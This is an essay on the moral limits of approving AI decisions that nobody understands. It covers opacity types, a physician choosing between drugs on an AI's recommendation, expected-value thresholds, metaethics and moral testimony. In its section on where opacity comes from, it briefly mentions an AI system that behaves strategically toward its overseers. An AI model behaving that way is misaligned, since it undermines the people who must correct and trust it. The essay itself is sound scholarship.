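# Limits of AI ethics frameworks when no human understands the decision being judged

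## What it means that nobody understands a decision

AI ethics frameworks are the principles, guidelines and laws by which professions, companies and governments try to keep the use of artificial intelligence within moral bounds. Many of them rely on an approver, a person who must consent before an AI system's proposal takes effect. The proposal might be a medical treatment, a loan refusal or a change to a computer program. This arrangement is much older than AI. Judges sign warrants that police officers draft, and ministers sign papers that civil servants write. But with AI, the approver often cannot follow why the system proposed what it did, and sometimes nobody else can either.

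An institution can get a decision approved by someone who doesn't understand it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper on delegating work to AI systems, points out that a person who understands nothing about an output can satisfy any rule that requires only a yes or a no. He accepts that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. He objects to approving an output "whose grounds nobody could retrieve if they tried".

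### What there is to grasp

The content of a decision is what someone chooses, on what grounds, against which alternatives, with what likely effects and at whose cost. An approver can be in the dark about some of this while seeing the rest quite clearly:

- She may not grasp the option itself. A hospital manager who accepts an update to the records software may have no idea what the update does.
- She may grasp the option and not the grounds. A loan officer knows exactly what "decline" means and cannot say why the system chose it for this applicant.
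- She may not grasp the effects, above all those that no single case shows.
- She may not grasp the moral weight: how much the effects matter, to whom, and whether they wrong anybody.

Felony sentencing in Virginia shows how the effects of decisions can be hard to see, and there the opacity came from people. Lumbroso cites a study of judges who were given the same risk score and used their discretion around it in racially patterned ways. The state did not require them to record their reasons in a form that a third party could assess, so the pattern was found only when a later econometric study looked at the sentences in aggregate. Each judge presumably understood the sentence he was handing down, but none of them could see the pattern.

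Moral weight is harder to separate from the rest. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, reports that most recent philosophical work treats moral understanding as grasping why an act is right or wrong, not merely knowing that it is. If that is correct, an approver who cannot tell what a decision does, or what supports it, will usually understand its moral weight poorly too. She can still understand part of it. For example, someone who knows no pharmacology can see that curing a rash does not justify a patient's death.

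### Knowing that and understanding why

An approver can read a system's recommendation off a screen without understanding why the system made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that a person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, while knowing very little else, whereas understanding is harder to achieve and involves seeing how things connect. In this report, understanding something means grasping why it is so well enough to explain it and to say what would follow if the facts were different. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote of locating a thing in "a network of possibility".

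Suppose a father tells his daughter that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. She now knows the cause, but she cannot say whether a better fuse would have prevented the fire or whether the house next door is at risk. A tradition that goes back to Aristotle holds that understanding is knowledge of causes, so on that view she understands at least a little. Many other philosophers deny that she understands, because she lacks the abilities that go with grasping how the wiring caused the fire. A person approving a decision needs those abilities, whether or not understanding requires them. For example, a physician who cannot say what the AI would have recommended for a different test result will find it hard to notice that the result in the file is wrong.

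A written explanation from the AI does not guarantee that the approver understands the decision, since she may only be able to repeat the explanation. She may also feel that she understands, but according to the encyclopedia, the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

It also matters what the approver is supposed to understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates understanding why something is so from "objectual" understanding, the grasp of a whole subject or system. With AI, people often have one without the other. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn’t do*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, and notes that someone may know how it works without knowing the reason for a particular move.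 An engineer can likewise know how a medical AI was trained and have no idea why it picked a particular drug for a patient.

A person can also understand a decision without understanding how the AI reached it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI generates its outputs, and cites earlier work arguing that people can gain the former without following every detail of the model's computation. Suppose that blood type determines which of two drugs will cure a patient. A physician who knows this, has evidence for it, and can check the patient's blood type understands why the recommended drug is the right one. She may know nothing about how the AI works, but that hardly matters for this decision. Requiring an approver to understand a decision therefore should not be read as requiring her to understand the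 machine. For Zhu and colleagues, whether understanding is adequate depends on who understands what, and for which purpose.

### Where the opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the people who use or judge it cannot follow the grounds for its output. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. It starts from a 2009 definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of the process that bears on whether to believe its result. The same output can therefore be opaque to a nurse but clear to an engineer, and it can become clear to the nurse a few days later. The definition is very strict because it requires knowing every element, and by its standard most of the equipment in a hospital is opaque to most of the staff. In Müller's view, people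 want justification only up to a point, though they want much more of it when the stakes are high.

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) gives the usual classification of why people don't understand a system's decisions. It considers systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, and names three sources of the problem. One is secrecy. A company or a state knows how its system works but doesn't disclose it, as when a bank tells an applicant only that "the system has decided", although it could find out why. Another is lack of training, which Burrell called technical illiteracy. The code may be open to inspection, but the person inspecting it cannot read code.

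Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the learned model itself. When a neural network learns to classify X-rays, a training procedure adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and nobody writes the rules. The resulting calculation has far more dimensions than anyone can hold in mind. An engineer with full access to it can see the numbers without learning why the network classified an X-ray as it did. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, calls this "cognitive mismatch" and treats it as the distinctive opacity of several powerful designs that developers often use for medical systems.

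Speed and volume can also keep people from understanding a decision, even when the machine's inner workings are not the obstacle. Lumbroso gives the example of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Several of them still ask a human to approve or deny a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system) when the human cannot realistically assess the consequences in the time available. An expert with a free afternoon might understand the same command.

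Institutions can add opacity of their own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's list with cases such as a system that behaves strategically toward its overseers and a company that governs itself. According to the same paper, Burrell separated the forms of opacity to match each with remedies that might work on it. Publishing source code does not help a clinician who cannot read it, and even if she learned to, she would still face a network that its own engineers cannot interpret. She may also have too many requests to handle to study each decision closely.

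### The hospital case

With a small addition, a standard example of choice under ignorance from moral philosophy illustrates the problem. The example comes from *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991), and *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) reprints it. A physician has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but the physician cannot tell which.

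Now add an AI system that recommends drug B, and a hospital that will not give the drug until the physician signs the order. She cannot follow the AI's grounds. She does know what the option is, what the alternatives are, and what is at stake. What she lacks is any reason of her own to prefer B to C, and so any view of her own about whether the patient will be cured or killed. (How reliable the AI would have to be before B beat the safe drug is a matter of arithmetic.)

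The case has three versions:

- In version one, a colleague understands why the AI chose B.
- In version two, nobody understands it yet, but specialists could work it out, given time and access.
- In version three, nobody can work it out, however long they try.

In Humphreys's terms, the recommendation in version one is opaque to the physician today, in version two to everybody today, and in version three to everybody at any time. Müller similarly calls opacity "shallow" when only the users don't understand the decision, "standard" when the expert analysts don't either, and "deep" when even the analysts' best efforts could not remove it. Some of these categories fit the hospital case only loosely. Müller's shallow kind mostly concerns people whom an institution keeps in ignorance, and he describes the standard kind partly by what experts can know even after research, which brings it close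 to the deep kind.

Version one, in which the person deciding doesn't understand the decision but other people do, is common. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying during the US Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, a case that turned partly on the modelling of emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Stevens did not follow the science, but people at the agency presumably did. The physician is in the same position. She can consult her colleague or ask him to take over the decision. Another expert can catch his mistakes, and someone can explain to the patient why he is getting drug B. Zhu and colleagues describe collective understanding as a capacity of people who have complementary knowledge and can find and combine it, so no one member has to understand everything. The remaining moral questions are whether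 the physician may take a colleague's word and whether she ought to have asked for it.

When nobody understands the decision, the physician has nobody to ask for the reason behind it. She can still trust the AI, but only on its record of how often it has been right about patients like this one, and a good record is weak evidence on whether this patient is the exception. Nobody can say which fact about him would have changed the recommendation from B to C, so nobody can tell whether a clerk entered that fact wrongly. Nobody can answer the patient's question. The physician's signature on the order provides what Caputo calls responsibility scrutability, meaning that outsiders can identify who is responsible for the act. It provides none of what he calls decisional scrutability, which is their ability to understand the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind it.

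Versions two and three also leave her with different choices. If specialists could work out the grounds for the AI's decision, she can prescribe drug A for the time being and ask them to investigate. This does little harm if the patient has a rash, but could do great harm if the patient has a fast-moving infection. If nobody could ever work out the grounds, asking is pointless, and she has to decide whether to rely on the AI's record or do without the AI.

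It is unclear how many real systems belong under version three. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes all systems built on neural networks, including large language models, as opaque both in practice and in principle. "In principle" seems too strong, at least for small networks. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes researchers who trained a small network on modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) and then worked out that it had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. They could decode this method only because they already knew the mathematics involved, and today's leading models are many orders of magnitude larger. Park says there is still no systematic theory of how such networks form concepts. This is evidence for version two on a very large scale, though some of those cases may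 turn out to be version three.

Mathematics also has an example of version two turning into version one. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points on a plane. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language. According to Park, they said that experts had to discuss, simplify and improve it before the field could absorb it. But a proof differs from a treatment order, and few recommendations will get the attention that these specialists gave to a famous problem.

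In the hospital case, the option itself is easy to understand, since any physician knows what it is to give drug B. With software, a person may not understand even the option they accept. Lumbroso had several AI systems build him an entire mobile application. He knew what the app should let a person do, but he did not know the programming language or the architecture, and he never read the code. He tested whether he could carry out each task in the specification, looked at screenshots, and read the reasons given for each design choice. By his own account, he could verify the reasons that concerned the app's purpose. He could read and challenge those about the implementation, but only somebody else could check them. This is one practitioner's report on his own project, and the project apparently went well, but he still accepted code that he did not directly understand.

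### Incomprehensible programs, 1976 and 2026

The worry is decades older than today's large learned models. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversational program ELIZA, published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. According to a University of St Andrews slide, he argued that people should keep many decisions away from computers, including law cases and battlefield planning, especially because large AI programs are "incomprehensible". According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he also argued that deciding is computation, which people can program, while choosing is the product of judgment, which can weigh things that have no common measure. Programs that everyone could read would answer the first argument but not the second.

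Weizenbaum also saw why institutions would not switch such programs off. In a passage that Nicholas Carr quoted on Edge in 2008, he wrote that a computer becomes "an indispensable component of any structure" once it is thoroughly integrated with that structure. Ronni Rosenberg, in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, argued that a system's incomprehensibility is strongly related to the need to trust it. Both wrote mostly about software that people had written by hand. Every line of it once had an author who could have explained it, unlike the numbers inside a neural network, which nobody wrote.

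It is hard to measure how much judgment institutions have since handed over. Caputo cites a US government inventory, updated in April 2026, in which federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and designated 445 of them "high-impact". The agencies were under orders to adopt AI faster while the government was cutting its expert staff. The inventory does not show how many of those uses end with an official approving something she cannot follow. Park asserts that institutions have begun to delegate judgment to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine, and names military logistics, financial risk and critical infrastructure among the areas where a model may advise. However, the essay is a plea for mathematics funding and gives no count.

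The clearest evidence is in software, where operators routinely get requests to approve commands that nobody has time to assess. Lumbroso notes that, increasingly, a second model vets these requests or the operator gets a summarized justification along with the command. Whether that justification helps her understand the command depends on what it contains.

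## Whether a decision can be right or wrong when nobody grasps it

An order for drug B can cure the patient even though nobody knows why the AI recommended it. Whether it was right to sign the order could be a question about how well the act fits the facts or about how well the physician decided with what she knew. People use the same words for both. Mason imagines that Jill, the physician in Jackson's original example, gave her patient the safe drug and later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure. Jill and her patient agree about all the facts, but she might naturally say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B, while the patient might as naturally say that she did the right thing and that prescribing B would have been wrong.

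We can also judge people in more than one way. Mason describes an officer, brainwashed by years in the army, who orders a court martial because he sincerely believes it is his duty. Someone could say that he did the right thing, meaning only that he followed his conscience. A physician who signs whatever appears on the screen because she sincerely thinks her duty requires it may deserve the same praise. But the patient cannot tell from this praise whether she decided reasonably or whether drug B will cure him.

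Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, distinguishes a principle about obligation from one about blame. Under the first, which he calls Access, an act is obligatory only if the person can know that it is. Under the second, an act is blameworthy only if the person could have known that it would be. Many philosophers reject the first and accept the second. On their view, a physician who signs a wrong order can be excused if she had no way of knowing it was wrong, but the order is still wrong.

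### The objective and the evidence-relative ought

In the objective sense, a person ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, including those nobody knows. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, suggest thinking of this as what an omniscient being would advise. In the evidence-relative sense, she ought to do what makes most sense given the evidence she has.

Jackson's drug example separates the two. Suppose B is the cure and C the killer, and the physician has no AI to consult. Objectively, she ought to prescribe B. She doesn't know which drug is the cure, but she knows that one of them would do better than the safe drug A. Jackson still thinks she clearly ought to prescribe A. His reason, as Mason quotes it, is that a guide to action must be present to the mind of the person acting, so ethics needs "a story from the inside".

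Some numbers help here. Let relief of the skin complaint be worth 60, a complete cure 100, and death −1000. The expected value of an order is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. With even odds on which of B and C is the cure, the orders compare as follows:

| Order | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
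| Drug B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| Drug C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

If the AI recommends B and *r* is the probability that it has picked the right drug, giving B is worth 100*r* − 1000(1 − *r*), or 1100*r* − 1000. This beats drug A only when *r* is greater than 1060/1100, or about 96.4%. Following an AI that is right 95 times in 100 is worth only 45, which is less than drug A, while following one that is right 99 times in 100 is worth 89, which is more.

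The threshold depends on the values as much as on the AI. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith 2011) sets out the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's version of the example, which uses milder values: 40 for a partial cure, 50 for a complete one and −100 for death. With those values, the AI would need to be right only about 93.3% of the time. Even the harsher values above look too mild, because under them following the AI would still be the better choice at 97% reliability, although three in every hundred patients would die of treatment for a rash. Anyone who finds that unacceptable should rate a death as worse than −1000 on this scale. At −100,000, the threshold rises to 99.96%.

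This is why an AI that reports only which drug is best doesn't give the physician enough information to decide. Kolodny and MacFarlane make the general point with a driver at a blind junction on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through would very probably turn out best, but he shouldn't do it. If the hazard were a mud puddle, with the same odds and the same ranking of outcomes, he might as well speed through. They credit the philosopher Allan Gibbard with the explanation that objective oughts only rank the options, while a choice under risk also depends on *how much* better or worse the outcomes are.

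### What the arithmetic settles and what it leaves out

If the physician has good evidence about *r* and defensible values, and assumes that the AI's past success rate holds for this patient, she can work out whether signing is reasonable. She doesn't need to know why the AI chose B. The calculation would work just as well with an AI that picked the wrong drug 97 times in 100, because she could order the other drug each time and get the same benefit as from an AI that was right 97 times in 100.

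The same arithmetic can be used to value understanding. If the physician understood which drug cures and why, she could give it with confidence, which is worth 100. Without an AI, that would be 40 points better than the safe drug. With an AI that is right 99 times in 100, it would be only 11 points better than following the AI. On this measure, understanding is worth less as AI systems improve, because it counts only as a means of giving the patient the right drug. The result can be the same in version one of the hospital case, where a colleague has seen why B is right, and in version three, where nobody ever will. Whether the physician has made her own moral judgment in either version is a separate question.

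It also matters who set the values. Mason notes that any evidence-relative view has to choose between the beliefs, probabilities and values a person actually has and the ones she should have. Jackson, on Mason's reading, used the agent's actual beliefs but the correct values. Mason prefers the beliefs, probabilities and values of a reasonable person, who needn't be perfectly rational. An AI system adds the values that its developers or training built into it. Suppose it recommends whichever drug has the highest expected value and scores a death as −1000, while the physician would score it as −100,000. If B has a 98% chance of being the cure, "give B" is correct by the system's values (78 against 60) but badly wrong by hers, and she can't tell this from the recommendation.

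The physician may also be unsure how much each outcome is worth. A review of Zimmerman's book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* gives the example of another physician, who can partially relieve her patient's condition without harm or cure it completely in one of two ways. One cure requires killing a dog, and the other requires destroying the last members of an unremarkable species of lichen. Her guru tells her that one of these would sacrifice something of immense importance, but won't say which. A conscientious physician would choose the harmless partial treatment, as in Jackson's case. Zimmerman therefore makes the values depend on evidence too, so each outcome counts for the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each value is. This method works only if the person deciding knows what the outcomes are, so a hospital manager who has no idea what a software update does can't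 use it.

Smith doubts that examples like Jackson's can show that the evidence-relative ought is the fundamental one. She uses a case that closely resembles approving an AI's proposal. Harry, a physician, has a patient with a tremor. If he does nothing, she might lose the use of her right foot. One treatment might cause her to lose the use of her left hand, and the other the use of her right hand, which would be even worse. Harry can't estimate the probabilities. A senior colleague reliably tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but gives him no figures. Smith thinks a conscientious physician would still do nothing, because he wouldn't risk the loss of a hand. If so, he knowingly departs from what he ought to do on the evidence-relative view, just as Jill knowingly departs from what is objectively best. An argument that refutes the objective view would then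 also refute the evidence-relative view, so Smith concludes that the argument is defective.

According to the review, Zimmerman replied that what a person ought to do depends only on the evidence they have actually taken into account. Harry hasn't worked out the probabilities, so they don't bear on what he ought to do. This gives the sensible result for Harry, and it would also let a physician choose drug A when an AI labels A "not optimal" without giving a confidence level. But the reviewer points out the strange consequence that an adviser's recommendation can come out true whichever option he names. Suppose you ask a trusted adviser whether to do C or D, and he knows that C would be a disaster. If he perversely recommends C, your evidence now favours C, so you ought to do C, just as you ought to do D if he recommends D.

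The same would hold for an AI that the physician has good reason to trust. Under the evidence-relative ought, she ought to give whichever drug it names, so it could never be mistaken about what she ought to do, even if it named the wrong drug and the patient died. The evidence-relative ought is the right standard for judging her decision to sign off, but judging the recommendation requires another standard. The obvious one is whether B was in fact the better drug, whether or not anyone understands that it was.

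### What moral theories need from a judge

Under standard consequentialism, an act's consequences, compared with those of the alternatives, completely determine whether it is right. This is Julia Driver's definition, which Hajek quotes in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. It doesn't require anyone to judge the act. If drug B cures the patient and the choice has no other relevant effects, giving it was right in all three versions of the hospital case, and opacity affects only who can tell. Jackson's version of consequentialism does require someone with beliefs about the outcomes. The physician meets this requirement because she knows what might happen to her patient, even though she can't follow the AI.

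Kant's test applies to a maxim, the principle on which a person acts. She must be able to will that everyone act on it. In version one, a physician who has talked to her colleague can act on the maxim of giving the drug that suits the patient's blood type. In version three she can't, and the only maxim left to test may be "approve what the system proposes". That maxim does badly on the test. Hospitals and patients rely on a physician's signature as a sign that she has considered the order. If every physician signed whatever the system proposed, nobody could rely on signatures that way, much as promises would become pointless in Kant's example if everyone made them without intending to keep them.

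She may have a better maxim, such as "follow a well-tested system when no human can do better and the patient accepts the risk". It seems everyone could act on that. But she would have signed for drug C on the same maxim if the AI had named C, so the test assesses her policy of signing and doesn't distinguish one order from the other. A Kantian could reply that choosing between two pills is a technical matter, and that the moral questions were about care and consent. That seems right for the pills but is much less convincing for a prison sentence, where choosing between five years and ten *is* the moral question.

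In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, book II, chapter 4, Aristotle observes that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at another's prompting without being a grammarian. To act virtuously, he says, a person must also know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm character. A physician who orders B because the AI recommended it looks rather like the person who produces a correct sentence at another's prompting. Still, Aristotle calls an act just when it is the kind of act a just person would do, so the order itself may be right. He also says that knowledge counts for little in having the virtues compared with the other two conditions, so the chapter does not require physicians to understand neural networks.

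Virtue ethicists have difficulty saying what a wise person would do about a choice that no one can understand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* argues that people of good character and trained judgment can use opaque systems responsibly if they also have a minimum of knowledge about what the system does. In one of its examples, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator reviews the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and does nothing further. She doesn't need to know why the system flagged the person because she can look for herself. In version three of the hospital case, the physician can't observe anything that would tell B from C. Good judgment can help her decide whether to use the AI at all, or whether this patient should have the safe drug, but it can't help her check the recommendation.

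T. M. Scanlon's test is whether an act can be justified to each person it affects. An act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Kiesewetter's *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* lists Scanlon among the philosophers who think what a person ought to do depends on the evidence, so a patient's death wouldn't by itself show that the physician had failed the test. A patient with a rash could reasonably reject a principle that exposed him to a 3% chance of death for the sake of a complete cure, however large the net benefit across all patients, but a patient with a fast-moving infection whose other options were all worse probably couldn't. Neither argument requires anyone to know why the AI chose B.

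But the grounds do matter in other decisions. A loan applicant may accept that a bank has to refuse some people and still reasonably object to being refused because of his race. If nobody can discover what the refusal was based on, nobody can say whether he has that objection. The grounds are part of what makes the refusal right or wrong, whereas the AI's grounds for choosing a drug are only a guide to which pill works. The patient's recovery will show whether that guide was good, but the applicant's later finances won't reveal why he was refused. A study of many refusals might expose a pattern, as it did with the Virginia sentences, without settling what happened in his case. Since Scanlon's test concerns whether a justification could be given, the refusal may well be wrong without anyone knowing it, and the bank can't honestly assure him that it was justified.

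### Whether moral truth needs someone to grasp it

These are all theories about which acts are right. Metaethics is the study of what kind of thing a moral judgment is and what, if anything, makes it true. Lu (2026) surveys the main positions in *Meta-ethics and AI*, including error theory. Error theorists hold that moral statements are systematically false because they presuppose objective moral facts and there are none. For them, "giving drug B was right" is false in every version of the hospital case, whether or not anyone understands the decision.

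Moral realists think there are objective moral facts, which leaves room for wrongs that nobody can detect. The philosopher Roy Sorensen gives an extreme example in *Unknowable Obligations* (1995). You face two buttons and have no way of finding out which is which. One will save the city of Greensboro. Pressing the other, or doing nothing, will destroy it. Sorensen says you ought to guess correctly and press the button that saves the city.

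Sider defends the view that nobody has an obligation she can't know about. If I press the wrong button and couldn't have known it was wrong, I have a good excuse, and he suggests that an act with such a good excuse doesn't seem wrong at all. He is more confident that this kind of ignorance removes blame than that it removes the obligation, and says he would like to stay agnostic about the obligation. A realist can accept or reject his view, because it could be an objective moral fact that obligations bind only people who are able to discover them.

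Sider's principle is less restrictive than it sounds, because he allows that a person could know that an act is obligatory from a reliable moral authority, even if she didn't know the facts that made it obligatory. An AI that is good at choosing drugs isn't a moral authority, but the physician already knows that she ought to cure her patient if she safely can. A sufficiently reliable prediction about B might therefore be enough for her to know that she ought to give it. On Sider's view, she could then be obliged to give B even in version three. In the buttons case, there is no reliable source to consult, so there is no obligation to press the right button.

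Under this principle ignorance can remove an obligation, but Sider holds that it can be wrong to keep oneself ignorant. He considers an heir who suspects that his parents' will requires a gift to charity and burns the will unread. Sider accepts that the heir is no longer obliged to make the gift, but says that he was obliged not to burn the will. Similarly, hospital administrators could turn version two into version three by deleting the only records from which specialists could work out the AI's grounds. On Sider's view, the deletion can be wrong even if none of the orders that physicians sign afterwards are.

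The case for undetected wrongs rests on more than imaginary buttons. The reviewer of Zimmerman's book considers a Nazi doctor who honestly believes that the suffering of the prisoners he experiments on counts for nothing. The reviewer insists that the prisoners had a right not to suffer this whatever he believed, and that people have always had such rights, even before anyone recognised them. The example strongly supports the claim that an act can be wrong even if the wrongdoer doesn't grasp that it is, but it gives weaker support to the idea of wrongs that *nobody* could ever grasp, because the prisoners understood what was happening to them.

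Ideal-observer theory holds that an act is right if a hypothetical impartial observer who knew all the relevant facts would approve of it. In version three, no human can work out the AI's grounds, but the observer knows by definition which drug cures, and knows the grounds too if they matter. So on this theory the decision is still right or wrong, although that may be of little use to the physician. The further the observer's mind is from any human mind, the harder it is for a human to say what the observer would approve of.

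Constructivists tie moral truth to a standpoint, such as that of any rational agent, or of people choosing rules to live by together. A conclusion can follow from a standpoint before anybody has drawn it, just as a long multiplication has an answer before anyone does it, so version two poses no problem for them. In version three, anybody can still weigh the consideration that "B will cure him", and a constructivist may need nothing more to reach a verdict on the drugs. Decisions whose moral reasons themselves exceed human comprehension are harder, because it is unclear how a human standpoint could yield a verdict that depends on reasons no human could take into account. A constructivist could say that there is no verdict on such a decision, only on the practice of delegating it. She could also imagine deliberators with greater powers than ours, but then her view becomes hard to distinguish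 from ideal-observer theory.

Expressivists face a different problem. They are non-cognitivists, who hold, in Lu's account, that moral statements are neither true nor false. For an expressivist, calling an act wrong expresses an attitude such as disapproval, so expressivists must explain what attitude someone can have toward an act she can't describe. She can disapprove of it under a partial description, such as "whatever it was that switched off the monitors on the ward". But if all she knows about a software update is that the system proposed it, her approval of the update is hardly more than approval of the system. Lu mentions quasi-realism, a variety of non-cognitivism that allows moral statements to be true or false in a minimal sense. A quasi-realist can therefore say that the update might be wrong although nobody knows it, but this doesn't give the hospital manager an attitude toward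 what the update does.

### Judging by conditionals

A defender of the approver could reply that she can judge a decision conditionally even if she can't grasp it. For example, she can say of any order, "if it kills without consent, it is wrong". Expressivists can make sense of this too. Lu cites the proposal that such conditionals express higher-order attitudes, meaning attitudes toward combinations of attitudes. On one version, the speaker disapproves of anyone who believes that an order kills without consent but doesn't disapprove of the order. She can hold that attitude without knowing anything about the order in front of her.

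The reply works well when someone can check the "if" part without understanding the rest. The physician can ask the patient whether he accepts the risk of dying, and refuse to sign if he doesn't. Afterward, anyone can see whether the patient died. Such conditionals can serve as vetoes even in version three.

Moral standards that depend on facts nobody knows are much less useful for deciding what to do under uncertainty. Kolodny and MacFarlane discuss a case in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. A flood is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides and one miner drowns. It seems true that the rescuers ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if they are in B. The miners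 are certainly in one or the other, yet the rescuers ought to block neither shaft.

Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong in the logic. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q", isn't valid in general. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that the puzzle can be solved without giving up modus ponens. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) proposes that the meaning of "ought" varies with context, which is meant to explain both why it depends on information and why modus ponens fails. Whichever view is correct, a physician without a reliable AI can accept "if B is the cure, I ought to give B" and "if C is the cure, I ought to give C", and know that one of them is the cure, but she should still give drug A.

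The conditional about killing without consent has a related weakness. Suppose the patient is unconscious and the AI is right 99 times in 100. The physician knows that the order would be wrong if it killed him, and that it probably won't. She can't tell from the conditional whether a 1% chance is small enough. To decide that, she needs the probabilities and values again, and a view about what the patient would have accepted.

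Conditionals also depend on a correct understanding of the options. In a variation on the miners case, an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but does understand how the water will flow. He can see that if the rescuers leave both shafts open, a wall will collapse and shaft B will flood completely, drowning everyone in it. Blocking A is now the choice that guarantees nine survivors. The rescuers' original conditionals included none of this, and leaving both shafts open, which they thought was safe, could have killed all ten miners.

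Finally, the approver has to know which conditionals to ask about. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* describes a targeting system that correctly identifies enemy combatants but misses facts that raise doubts about whether soldiers should attack them. Its developers could not have trained it on every fact that might matter, and an approver likewise cannot list every relevant conditional. Someone who understands a decision can notice a problem that nobody thought to list, whereas a physician who checks only for death and consent would approve an order that left her patient blind.

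## Whether relying on an AI's verdict counts as moral judgment

A physician who can't follow the AI's grounds may still believe that giving drug B is right because a reliable system recommended it. Philosophers have long argued about the same situation between two people. Moral testimony is someone's word that something is right or wrong, taken as a reason to believe it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) calls it "pure" when no reasons come with it. Suppose you are unsure whether eating meat is permissible, and a friend tells you that it isn't. Nobody minds if you trust her about whether animals can suffer, or if you hear her arguments and decide for yourself. But many philosophers find it odd to adopt her verdict just because she gave it.

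They mostly agree that there are exceptions. Children may trust moral testimony, and so may adults who have good reason to think their own judgment is biased. Hills cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it except in flagrant cases. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even though he couldn't see their reasons. Similarly, a physician who knows that she underestimates some patients' pain might do well to let a carefully tested AI correct her.

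### Moral understanding and moral worth

Hills explains the oddity by saying that pure testimony doesn't give people moral understanding. On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can do six things:

- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that the act is wrong when she learns the reason
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason
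- supply the reason when she learns that the act is wrong
- supply the right reason in the similar case too

A surgeon who understands why it is wrong to operate without consent can see that the same objection applies when she learns that a patient signed a form in a language he can't read, but a surgeon who knows only that her boss forbade the last operation can't see this. Hills compares moral understanding to know-how, which people usually have to acquire through practice.

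Hills thinks moral understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases, and partly because an act can't have moral worth without it. Moral worth is the credit a person earns for doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds someone who means well but gives the right change only because another person told him to. His act is right, she says, but it lacks moral worth because he didn't choose it for the reasons that make it right.

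The physician who signs for drug B resembles the obedient shopkeeper only if she takes the AI's word that the risk is worth running, not just its estimate of the odds. She knows that a cure would be good for the patient, that killing him would be terrible, and that he has agreed to the risk. If the AI tells her only that B has a 99% chance of being the cure, she can draw the moral conclusion herself and explain it to anyone who asks. She lacks pharmacological knowledge, but nobody in this debate objects to taking an expert's word on that.

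Julia Markovits argues that an action based on testimony can still have moral worth. As Hills reports her argument, if a doctor tells me to take a medicine, I have good reason to take it, and if I take it for that reason, I have surely done the right thing for the right reason. Hills doubts that Markovits can then explain what a moral expert has that her listener lacks. Her doubt seems fair where the expert's advice is moral. But Markovits's example is medical, and it supports giving the physician credit when she took only a medical fact from the AI.

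### Why a true verdict might not be enough

Philip Nickel, quoted in Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, objects to moral testimony for a different reason. He argues that morality guides people through their recognition of what it requires, so they have to act from an understanding of moral claims. In his example, a friend asks you for money to pay his rent. You suspect he will spend it on drugs, and your mother tells you to lend it only once he has got his life together. If he asks why you refused, "because my mother told me so" is hardly a satisfying answer. A patient who asks why he is getting drug B could be just as dissatisfied with "because the system recommended it", though he might accept "because it cures 99 out of 100 patients like you".

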